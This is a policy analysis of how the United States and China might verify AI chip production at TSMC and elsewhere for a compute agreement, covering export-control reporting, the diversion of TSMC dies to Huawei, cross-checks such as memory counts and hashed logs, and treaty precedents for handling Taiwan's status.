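Washington is better placed to monitor TSMC than any other government. It already makes agreements with Taipei through AIT and TECRO, and American export controls already apply to what TSMC makes. It also has legal authority over TSMC's main AI customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that American designers have reserved virtually all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. Taipei would find the arrangement easier to approve, because the referendum that Taiwanese law requires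 for political agreements with the mainland would probably not apply to an agreement with Washington.

A modest precedent dates from 2021, when the Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world about their supply chains and TSMC answered voluntarily, without disclosing data on individual customers. A compute agreement would need much more disclosure.

### What Washington can already see

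The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set out its main rule for chip factories in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires TSMC to presume that any processor made on a 16-nanometre or finer process is a controlled AI chip, which it needs a licence to export. TSMC can set the presumption aside if the US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer. It can also do so if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, provided that TSMC or a packaging company on an American list packaged it and vouches for the count.

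Approved designers are 33 companies that the US government has vetted, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Authorised designers are companies outside that list that have headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries and agree to let TSMC report on them. Every quarter TSMC must tell the bureau which controlled chips, and how many, it sold to each authorised designer. It does not have to report sales to approved designers.

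The reports therefore leave out nearly all the chips that a compute agreement would count. They will also cover less over time, because TSMC can stop reporting on an authorised designer once the bureau approves it. The rule is meant to catch smugglers, and Washington would have to extend the reporting to Nvidia and the other approved firms to produce a total.

It is also unclear how far the bureau enforces the rule. In April 2026 it moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026), which suggests that it considers the rule to be in force. But the House Select Committee on China considers it ambiguous whether TSMC can send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. The analyst Chris McGuire said that the bureau's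 May 2026 guidance had not settled the question (Tom's Hardware, *US closes loophole*).

Washington could get more information from the chip designers. It could, without asking Taipei, require Nvidia to hand over its own copies of its orders and delivery records. The government already gets some counts through export licences. Since January 2026, a company that applies to sell certain AI chips to China must state how many units of the same product it has shipped in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that shipments to China may not exceed half of that number. These counts cover only chips weak enough to qualify, so they leave out Nvidia's most powerful products.

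All of this information comes from companies' own statements. Monitors at TSMC could check those statements by following wafers through the fab, watching the tests, seeing the failed dies destroyed, and counting the finished chips as they leave packaging. This would make it much harder to hide chips by underreporting yield. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that a foundry that sends its dies elsewhere for packaging may not know how powerful the final product is, and monitoring would help with this problem too. The monitors would need the same access at ASE and other packaging firms.

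### How the figures would reach Beijing

No government has published a plan for sharing TSMC's figures in this way. A workable version would probably have five steps:

1. Washington and Beijing agree what counts as an AI chip, in what unit to add up different models, and at which point in production to count them.
2. AIT and TECRO sign an agreement that admits American monitors to named plants. A Taiwanese ministry authorises TSMC to show them certain records, and lists the figures that may go to Beijing.
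3. The monitors check the records on TSMC's premises and take only totals away.
4. Taipei receives each report before Beijing does, and has a few days to object to any figure that is not on the list.
5. Washington sends the report to Beijing under the compute agreement.

Washington would have to keep the list of shared results short. If Beijing received both the number of wafers and the number of working processors, it could calculate TSMC's yield. Washington should therefore send the total number of working processors and withhold the wafer counts. It should also combine the totals for all chip designers to hide each company's orders, although Beijing could still make a good guess at Nvidia's because Nvidia is so large.

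Beijing would also want other figures, such as how many finished chips were in storage and how many the monitors could not account for. None of these figures would help a competitor make chips.

Taipei's written authorisation would protect the monitors from prosecution under the National Security Act. Taipei could also publish the totals itself, so that Washington could repeat them in its report without anyone disclosing a secret to China. Publication would also make it easier for Washington to say that it was not acting as a mediator between Taipei and Beijing, a role that the Six Assurances rule out.

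### How large an error would matter

The main weakness of the arrangement is that the United States would be reporting on chips made mostly for its own companies. Monitors at TSMC would help catch a company that hid chips from Washington, but they would not help Beijing if Washington itself wanted to hide chips, for example for a secret military project.

A fairly small error in Washington's report could leave a lot of computing power uncounted. IFP projected that American production would reach 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Feith (2026), the former White House official, repeated the figures to a Senate committee in June to argue for stronger export controls. If the report understated American production by between 0.9% and 2.3%, it would omit as much computing power as Huawei was projected to produce that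 year.

IFP counts chips in units of the B300, an Nvidia chip from 2025. It converts other chips to B300s by total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. By this measure, one B300 equals about 3.8 of Nvidia's older H100s or about five of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Huawei's range would therefore be roughly 310,000 to 800,000 chips if they were all 910Cs. The measure ignores differences in memory and software.

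IFP counts chips designed by American companies as American production, wherever they are made. Most come from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, but some now come from Arizona. Many leave the United States or never enter it. IFP assumes that a quarter of the chips not sold to China go to American partners, which would leave about 5.2 million B300-equivalents for the United States. Huawei's output is 1.2% to 3.1% of that smaller number.

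The 6.89 million figure is also a rough projection from October 2025. IFP estimated Nvidia's output at 4.34 million and divided it by 0.63, Nvidia's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, to get a total for all American designers. If Nvidia's share were 64% instead of 63%, the total would fall by about 108,000, which is within the range for Huawei.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production higher, at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 230,000 B300-equivalents. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents, so Washington would have to hide nearly 4% of Nvidia's output for the hidden amount to equal Huawei's production.

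Washington could make errors of this size without trying to cheat. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell chips. According to Epoch AI, he was counting dies, and each chip contains two. Counting chips when they are sold would also miss unsold stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025. The H200 has about the same processing performance as the H100, so the unsold stock came to some 185,000 B300-equivalents.

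According to IFP's figures, American companies produce at least 43 times as much AI compute as Huawei, and an error of 2% would hardly change that. But the missing chips could matter a great deal under a strict limit. The smallest training run that MIRI's draft would ban would take 384 H100s about a month. A hidden stock of 62,000 B300-equivalents has the processing power of about 235,000 H100s and could in principle finish the same run in just over an hour.

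### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

American export records and TSMC's own checks have failed to reveal a very large customer, Huawei. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after Washington tightened its rules. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal (2025). The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware.

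Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies to this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei (The Japan Times (2025)). IFP puts the number at 2.9 million, enough for 290,000 B300-equivalents once packaged with memory. By its estimate, American companies produced 923,000 B300-equivalents in 2024, so the diverted dies were equal to nearly a third of that year's American output, though TSMC made them over more than one year.

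Outsiders also underestimated the scale at first. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (October 2024), Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala thought Huawei had obtained thousands of TSMC wafers, a small number compared with what the Chinese foundry SMIC was making for it. Three million dies of this size would take tens of thousands of wafers. A year later, IFP reported that every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained dies from TSMC.

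Sophgo says it gave TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with Huawei, and Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. A foundry cannot tell from a design file who originally developed the chip or who will use it, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out. But the order should have looked suspicious, because a little-known company was submitting a design with tens of billions of transistors. TSMC has since become more careful, and in early 2025 it dropped another customer, PowerAIR of Singapore, after an internal investigation.

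TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered it to stop sending Chinese customers any chips at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the department's investigation. That would be unusually large. In 2023 Seagate paid $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of hard drives. The department usually starts with a letter listing the alleged violations and a proposed penalty, and the company has 30 days to reply. Taiwan News reported that the department had taken no formal action at the time, and it is unclear whether it has charged or fined TSMC since.

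TSMC knew how many dies it had made for Sophgo, but apparently did not know that they were going to Huawei. A monitor who counted every advanced die leaving the fab would have included them in the total, but under the wrong customer's name. If Washington reported only on orders from companies it recognised as AI chip designers, the total would have been wrong too. An American agency could use an intermediary in the same way to hide chips from Beijing, so the report would have to cover every die capable of AI work, whoever ordered it.

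### Ways to check the American figures

Beijing would want evidence that did not depend on trusting Washington. TSMC could provide some by running its production log through a cryptographic hash function each week to produce a short string of characters, which Beijing would keep. The string does not reveal the log's contents, but changing a single entry would produce a different string. If Beijing later challenged a total, an examiner acceptable to both sides could open part of the log and check that nobody had altered it.

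The examiner could open a random sample of batches rather than all of them. If 2.3% of the batches in the log had false entries, and the examiner could recognise a false entry, opening about 130 batches would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.9% were false, it would take about 330. A sealed log can still be wrong, since someone may have entered a false number when the batch was logged. Sampling the log also would not reveal batches that nobody had entered.

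The totals could also be compared with companies' revenue. If Washington hid 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, at around $40,000 each, it would also have to hide $2.5 billion to $6.4 billion in sales. This would be risky, because Nvidia could be prosecuted for publishing false accounts. But public accounts are too vague to reveal a gap of that size. Epoch AI used Nvidia's revenue and reported prices to estimate that the company had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million implied by Huang's statement. Such estimates are imprecise because prices vary between customers and some of the revenue comes from selling whole servers.

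Google's chips are harder to check this way because the company uses many of them in its own data centres and does not disclose how many it buys. Epoch has to estimate the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. An auditor with access to invoices could produce a much better estimate, but Beijing would then be relying on the auditor.

Memory supply records offer another comparison and are perhaps the most useful independent check. Each B300 contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 62,000 hidden chips would need about 500,000 stacks and 160,000 would need nearly 1.3 million. Two of the three main suppliers are South Korean, so Washington would need their help to hide the deliveries or would have to keep them from noticing where the memory went.

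However, public estimates of components are no more precise than those of revenue. Epoch AI's estimates of how many wafers TSMC shipped from its 3-nanometre process in each quarter of 2025 were between 4% and 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Chips are also sold about two months after they are packaged, so the components used in one quarter never match the chips sold in it. Comparisons with public data could expose a large fraud, but not one as small as Huawei's output.

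Inspectors could test a random sample of finished chips to see whether they match their descriptions. This would catch a manufacturer that labelled a powerful AI chip as a weaker one. Washington already requires an independent laboratory in the United States to do similar tests on the chips it allows American companies to sell to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The Sophgo case also shows how much a teardown can reveal. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

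A third party could examine all the records and certify the totals without passing the details to Beijing. Choosing the certifier would raise the same difficulties as choosing third-party inspectors. The certifier would also need access to the fabs, because with the records alone it could only check Washington's arithmetic. If Taipei had to admit neutral engineers, the arrangement would lose much of its simplicity.

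The United States and China could also install cameras and counters that engineers from both sides had examined and sealed, so that neither side could alter the readings without the other noticing.

The best arrangement would probably combine sealed logs, memory suppliers' records and a certifier with the right to visit. A cheater would then have to falsify records consistently at several companies in different countries. Beijing would still have no direct way to detect a fab line or packaging plant that Washington had left out of the arrangement, so it would have to compare the reported totals with other evidence, such as chip counts at data centres.

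### What Beijing would offer in return

Washington would want a similar report on China's fabs. In the simplest exchange, both sides would self-report, the United States on TSMC and China on SMIC and the factories linked to Huawei.

The Chinese report would be at least as hard to check. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. Washington had put only one of the two on its trade blacklist. They also found unlisted fabs next door to or across the street from listed ones, and suspected that these fabs shared equipment. An inspector who counted wafers in only one of two connected buildings could miss any that moved between them, so Beijing would have to declare whole sites.

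False yield reports would also distort the Chinese total more than TSMC's. IFP cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI processors work, compared with 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Understating the yield by 10 percentage points would conceal half of the working chips at a Chinese fab with a true yield of 20%, but only an eighth at TSMC if its true yield were 80%.

Beijing has its own reasons to keep the figures secret. Washington could use an honest report to judge how well its export controls were working. Reporting very low output at Huawei would be an admission of weakness, and reporting high output might lead Washington to tighten the controls. Declaring existing chips would be even more awkward, because Beijing would have to either admit that Chinese companies had smuggled chips or leave them out. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000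 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and that these chips made up about a third of the country's computing power.

Both reports would therefore need protection from export-control enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security has the expertise to monitor TSMC, but it also punishes companies that break its rules. TSMC would be reluctant to show its records to an agency that has been investigating it over Sophgo, and Beijing would not report on its fabs if the bureau could use the information to blacklist them. A separate American office could do the monitoring, under a rule against using the figures for enforcement. Congress might well object, since several of its members want stricter controls.

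Arms control gives limited support for self-reporting. The first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, in 1972, did not provide for inspections. Neither side had to take the other's word, because each used satellites to count the other's launchers, but satellites cannot count chips inside a fab.

Beijing might accept self-reporting in an agreement that only exchanged information, because it would learn something about American production and a false figure would do it little harm. If China had to limit its own chips, Beijing would probably demand independent access to TSMC's records, and Washington would demand the same at SMIC. Beijing would then have to decide whether knowing TSMC's output was worth letting foreigners into the fabs it has built to escape American controls.

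## Counting chips without entering factories in Taiwan

Most of the world's data centres are in countries whose status nobody disputes. If inspectors could count AI chips there, or the memory and machines used to make them, the United States and China might not have to agree on how to describe Taiwan's status. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives this idea some support by arguing that strict governance of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

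### Registering chips on arrival

An agreement could require data centres to register every AI chip they install. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, in addition to inspection visits, the chips could report their location remotely. In one common design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server.

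Inspecting a data centre would require the consent of its owner and the host government. The United States and China could admit each other's inspectors at home. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and other hosts would need separate agreements, but both powers recognise these governments and can sign with them. Only inspections in Taiwan would raise the dispute over its status, and data centres there hold a small share of the world's chips.

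Like any declaration, the register would miss hidden chips. Remote location checks would not fix this, because inspectors must know which chips should respond to the checks. They would need a list of serial numbers from the manufacturer, and for most AI chips that list would originate in Taiwan.

### The number that does not balance

As an example with an invented figure, suppose Taiwan's factories make a million AI chips in a year and inspectors try to trace them all.

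| Where the chips are | Number | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in declared data centres | 700,000 | Inspectors at the data centres |
| In stock | 100,000 | Auditors at warehouses |
| Exported to countries outside the agreement | 120,000 | Customs officers |
| Scrapped | 30,000 | Auditors who see the broken chips |
| Missing | 50,000 | Nobody directly |
| **Total produced** | **1,000,000** | TSMC and the packaging companies |

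Suppose a manufacturer makes 1 million chips and 50,000 go missing. Inspectors can find most of the other 950,000 without visiting a factory. To learn how many are missing, they have to subtract those 950,000 from the number produced, which they don't know without production records. If the manufacturer reports making only 950,000 chips, the totals match and the inspectors won't notice the missing 50,000.

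Outside estimates would not solve this. If analysts used company revenues to estimate production to within 10%, they could say only that it was between 900,000 and 1,100,000 chips, so anywhere from zero to 150,000 could be missing.

Outsiders had this difficulty when they tried to count the dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei, though TSMC could have looked the number up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought Huawei had obtained up to two million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Later estimates came to nearly three million.

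Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, suggests that TSMC publish a cryptographic hash of its existing production database now, to protect those records before anyone needs them. TSMC could later do the same with its weekly logs. A hash published before the negotiations would be more credible than one published when TSMC might already be under pressure. TSMC could do this without admitting visitors, but someone would eventually have to read the records, and Taiwan's trade-secret law would then apply.

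### Working back from memory, machines and assembly

Counting high-bandwidth memory, which could help to check the US figures, is also the best substitute for a production count. Inspectors could count the stacks that SK Hynix and Samsung ship and divide by the number of stacks in each chip. South Korea would have to consent, and it has its own law protecting core technologies. The United States could require the same figures from Micron, though Micron makes some of its memory in Taiwan.

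In the invented example, each chip might use eight memory stacks, and the memory makers might report shipping 8.4 million, enough for 1,050,000 chips. Packaging ruins some of the stacks. If it ruined enough for 100,000 chips, the factories made 950,000 and none are missing, but if it ruined enough for only 50,000, they made a million and 50,000 are missing. Only staff at the packaging plant, which is in Taiwan, know how many stacks were ruined.

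Counting stacks also gives little information about computing power unless inspectors know which chips they went into. Eight million stacks would be enough for a million of Nvidia's B300s, which use eight each, or 1.6 million of its older H100s, which use five. The B300s would have more than twice the total processing performance. A count of new shipments would also miss AI chips that use other kinds of memory, as well as any made with old stocks. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei stockpiled high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect.

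The Dutch government could supply a list of every extreme ultraviolet lithography machine that ASML has sold. The machines are enormous, and ASML's engineers install and maintain them, so TSMC could hardly equip a secret fab without ASML knowing. But the list shows only what a fab could make, and TSMC uses most of its advanced capacity for products other than AI chips, such as phone processors.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 3.4 million wafers on its 3- and 5-nanometre processes in 2025. The 6.89 million B300-equivalents that IFP projected for American companies in 2026 would take roughly 290,000 wafers, or 8% of that total, assuming two dies per chip and 48 working dies per wafer. TSMC could therefore double its output of AI chips without buying more machines, by making somewhat fewer phone processors. The machines' logs would show how heavily TSMC used them, but the logs are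 in Taiwan and TSMC would have to release them. A list of these machines would also miss China's fabs, which use older lithography equipment because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them the newest kind.

Server assembly plants are a better place to count finished chips. Inspectors in Mexico and the United States could record each chip as workers fitted it to a circuit board. Both governments and the assembly companies, many of them Taiwanese, would have to agree. The inspectors would not see servers assembled in Taiwan or loose chips that a buyer shipped elsewhere. An agreement could require manufacturers to send all bare dies abroad for packaging, so that customs officers could count them on arrival, but no other country has enough packaging capacity. Customs officers would also miss any dies that never left Taiwan.

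Satellite monitoring requires no one's permission and can show a new fab going up, and perhaps whether an existing one is running. Electricity data could confirm that a fab is running, but detailed figures would have to come from TSMC or Taiwan's state-owned power company. Neither source distinguishes a fab that makes phone processors from one that makes AI chips, since both run day and night. A fab could make the eight wafers of chips needed for the smallest training run banned in MIRI's draft without visibly changing its power use.

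### What Arizona changes

Washington could admit inspectors to TSMC's plants in Arizona without asking Taipei. By January 2026 the company had pledged $165 billion for six fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre there, according to the Taipei Times. It has since bought more land next to the site, possibly for two more fabs. The total may already be out of date, because TSMC has expanded its Arizona plans several times, as the Stimson Center notes.

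One of the six fabs has been in volume production since late 2024. TSMC plans to start mass production at the second in the second half of 2027 and has begun building the third. In January it was still seeking construction permits for the fourth and for its first American packaging plant. The Taipei Times expects all six to be in volume production only after 2030. The wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging, so an inspector in Phoenix could count the dies leaving the fab but would need to know what happened to them in Taiwan.

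Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said in January that the administration wanted to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taipei expects a much slower shift. Its economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, projected that Taiwan would have about 85% of capacity at 5 nanometres and below in 2030, and about 80% in 2036, with the United States holding the other 20%. TSMC estimates that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced processes will be in the United States once its Arizona plans are complete. Under both projections, most of the capacity stays in Taiwan. TSMC is also considering at least ten more advanced plants there, so the number of wafers made on the island could rise even as its share falls.

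But these shares cover all advanced chips, and AI chips need only a small part of the wafers. If 8% of TSMC's advanced output was enough for American AI chips in 2026, a fifth of a larger total might be enough in 2036, as long as demand for AI chips did not grow much faster than capacity. A compute agreement that limited production might make this more likely. The United States and China could then agree that TSMC would make AI chips only in Arizona, where American and Chinese inspectors could watch every wafer.

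The parties would still have to check that nobody was making AI chips in Taiwan. This might be easier than counting them, because any large delivery of high-bandwidth memory to the island would be suspicious. But a small violation would go unnoticed unless someone could enter the fabs. Taipei would also have strong reasons to refuse the plan, since it would be giving up the industry that makes the United States depend on Taiwan. The plan could not work until Arizona had enough packaging plants, so it would be of little use for an agreement in the next few years.

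### How many chips can go missing

The world already has many AI chips that nobody can account for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates a 90% chance that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, the same range that Feith cited. The median estimate is 660,000, or about 3% of the world's AI compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

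Epoch estimated the figure in two ways. First, it added up known allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling is largely a guess. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%. Second, it estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips in China and how many chips each sold. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Epoch combined the two, giving more weight to the first because court documents support parts of it.

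One of the allegations resembles the invented account above. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 was noticed because the number of imports was known. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

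Most of the smuggled chips left the factory as ordinary sales and were diverted later, so better factory records alone would not have found them. Finding them would take inspections of data centres, warehouses and resellers. Inspectors could use the factory records to work out how many chips they still had to find, and so when they could stop. Epoch's upper estimate is more than five times its lower one, which is too wide a range for two rivals to base a strict limit on.

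### Plan A and its 98.5%

The best-known plan for tracking chips mainly at data centres is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

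Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. Factories could sell only to licensed customers. A second post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, adds that factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspection, and that buyers would need permission to resell.

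The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, according to Astral Codex Ten, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* similarly says that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

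Epoch's search of public information found the sites of only 15% of frontier AI chips. Governments could do much better by demanding company records, but the 98.5% figure is a forecast of what they would find. Customer records also can't be used to trace a chip once a front company has bought it. If Beijing declared its legal chips and hid the smuggled ones, it would be hiding about a third of China's compute, based on the median smuggling estimate. Those chips would matter less by 2028 or 2029, when the two countries make their deal in the scenario, because the world's stock would be much larger. But smugglers would also have had several more years to add to them.

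Plan A accepts that some chips would stay hidden. It calculates that a country using the missing 1.5% for a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over its rival. The plan therefore depends on the hidden share staying small, so it relies on auditors in the chip factories to make sure that every new chip goes to a licensed data centre. The US and China would both take part, which would put Chinese auditors in TSMC's fabs, the form of inspection that Taipei would find hardest to accept.

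Astral Codex Ten calls control of the chip supply "easy" because the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The post names TSMC among the factories, so Taiwan must be one of the client states. It does not explain how Taipei would consent or how Beijing would sign a document that treated Taiwan as a state. In Kokotajlo's more cautious version, in 80,000 Hours, every country that controls part of the chip supply chain would eventually join the agreement and regulate its own companies. That would give Taipei a role, but Beijing has spent decades denying Taiwan this kind of membership.

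In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A for treating Taiwan and other third parties as peripheral. He expects them to bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology before they cooperate. The terms Taipei could ask for in return for access support his view. The remark about leashes is partly true, because Washington has control over TSMC's equipment and software, but Washington could not use that control to get a Chinese auditor admitted to Taiwan.

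### Which agreements could do without the fabs

An agreement to share information about AI incidents or to test models before release would not need a chip count. The two governments could instead regulate what happens inside very large data centres, for example by requiring notice of the biggest training runs. They could use satellites and visits to find these sites. They could also freeze construction of such sites for a year or two. Some chips would go uncounted in each case, but a government would need a great many of them, and a lot of electricity, to gain much by cheating.

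Inspectors would still need production records to verify a limit on how many AI chips each side may make, or a ban on small training runs. If 1.5% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips stayed hidden, about 300,000 chips would be missing from the count, and the smallest run that MIRI's draft would ban needs only a few hundred. Beijing would also need production records before it accepted any fixed ratio between Chinese and American computing power, since a small error in the American total could exceed everything Huawei makes.

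Agreements that set a generous limit on each country's total compute fall in between, and for these, length matters most. In the invented example, 5% of a year's chips went missing. If that happened every year, the share of all chips accounted for would fall towards 95% as new chips replaced old ones, even if it began at 98.5%. Washington and Beijing could tolerate that for a year or two, but not for the decade or more that Plan A is meant to last. They could start with data centres and memory suppliers and make renewal depend on access to Taiwan's production records. Taipei would then have the time and leverage to negotiate its terms.

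## Whether an inspection arrangement would strengthen Beijing's claim

Taiwan's status would be the hardest term for Taipei to negotiate. Taipei would worry that admitting inspectors to TSMC could, years later, help Beijing argue that Taiwan is part of China, while Beijing would worry that the inspectors' paperwork treated Taiwan as a country. The law protects both governments better than they might expect, but Taiwan has still lost standing in international bodies through routine administration.

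### What counts as recognition

Governments choose whether to recognise a state. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, an inter-American treaty that the United States ratified, allows for tacit recognition, but only through an act that implies an intention to recognise. Lawyers interpret this narrowly, so exchanging ambassadors would qualify, but holding talks, trading or signing a limited agreement would not. American and Chinese ambassadors began holding regular talks in 1955, more than 20 years before Washington recognised the PRC.

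The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 raised a similar problem, because East Germany wanted to join and Washington did not recognise it. The treaty had three depositaries, the governments that keep the signed originals and accept new signatures. East Germany signed in Moscow, and the Kennedy administration told the Senate that this did not amount to American recognition.

A government can also weaken a territorial claim by staying silent. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, largely because Thailand had not objected to a French map that put the temple on the Cambodian side. The court also noted that Siam had not protested when a French official received a Siamese prince at the ruins under the French flag in 1930. If inspectors arrived at a fab with papers marked "Taiwan, China" and Taipei did not object, Beijing could later argue that Taipei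 had accepted the label.

Courts give little weight to what a government does to improve its case after a dispute has begun, and this dispute dates from 1949. A court is also unlikely to hear the dispute, because only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice and Beijing does not accept its general jurisdiction. An inspection would therefore have mainly diplomatic effects, such as changes in how other governments and international officials described Taiwan.

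Negotiators usually deal with such risks through a non-prejudice clause, in which the parties agree that nothing in the agreement changes their positions on a disputed legal question. In a chip agreement, the clause could read: "Nothing in this agreement, and nothing done under it, affects any position on the status of any territory." This would stop either party from legitimately using the inspections as evidence of Taiwan's status, though it would not settle who owns Taiwan.

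### The Antarctic Treaty

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed a treaty that bans military activity on the continent and keeps it open to science.

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a country that signs does not give up or weaken its own claim, or accept anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing that happens can support or undermine a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

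Article VII lets each country with a vote under the treaty appoint observers, who may enter any station at any time and examine its equipment without a claimant's permission. Under Article VIII, they are subject only to their own country's jurisdiction. Several Chinese stations stand on land that Australia claims. Australian observers may inspect them, but these visits are not evidence of who owns the land. Beijing joined the treaty in 1983 and has sent out its own inspection teams, so it has decades of experience with this kind of clause.

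The Antarctic system works because every government that had a claim or ran a station signed the treaty. Unlike Antarctica, Taiwan has a permanent population and a local government that could refuse entry, and that government would probably not be a signatory. A similar clause covering "the parties' positions", signed only by Washington and Beijing, would protect their positions but not Taipei's.

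The drafters could extend the clause to "any authority that admits inspectors". Beijing might resist, but both governments already have terms for Taipei that do not call it a state. Chinese officials speak of the "Taiwan authorities", and the US Taiwan Relations Act refers to the "governing authorities on Taiwan".

### Berlin's "relevant area"

After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Berlin into four sectors. By 1971 the three western sectors had close links with West Germany, although East German territory surrounded them. The western powers maintained that all four governments still shared responsibility for the whole city. Moscow considered East Berlin the capital of East Germany and would negotiate only about the western sectors.

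The four governments signed the Quadripartite Agreement that September without resolving this. Its general provisions refer to "the relevant area", which the western powers could take to mean all of Berlin, while Moscow could take it to mean West Berlin. The preamble adds that the four agreed "without prejudice to their legal positions".

The practical provisions are much more precise. Moscow promised that civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin would move unimpeded. Hauliers could seal their lorries before departure, and East German guards would then normally check only the seals and documents. The agreement left further details to "the competent German authorities", which allowed the two German governments to negotiate with each other.

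Arguments over the agreement continued. The English text mentions "ties" between West Berlin and West Germany. West German translators used *Bindungen* (bonds), while East German translators used *Verbindungen*, which can mean only transport links. When West Germany opened a federal environment agency in West Berlin in 1974, East Germany responded by interfering with traffic for a time. But the agreement lasted until German reunification in 1990.

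The Berlin agreement lasted because each signatory could keep its promises. Moscow could make East Germany comply, and the western powers had supreme authority in their own sectors. Each side also wanted something from the other. The western powers wanted access to Berlin settled, and Moscow wanted West Germany to ratify their 1970 treaty, which West Germany would not do until the powers had settled access.

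Washington can put pressure on Taipei but cannot order it to open a fab, and Beijing can do neither. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a "relevant area" that included Taiwan, it would look to Taipei like great powers deciding its future. "Relevant facilities" would be a better term because it refers only to the buildings, not the land beneath them. The "competent authorities" could then be whoever issues the entry permits.

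### Taiwan's place in the WTO and APEC

The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its trade, so its members did not have to decide whether Taiwan was a state. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, the islands where Taipei collects customs duties. The terms came from a 1992 understanding that China would join first and that the titles of Taiwan's representatives would have no implications for sovereignty. China joined three weeks before Taiwan.

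Beijing gets no annual vote on Taiwan's WTO membership, and the WTO has no ordinary procedure for expelling a member. But new documents can still cause disputes over wording. One such dispute delayed Taiwan's entry into the WTO's government procurement agreement for years. Taiwan joined in 2009, with a statement that the terms in its documents had no implications for sovereignty.

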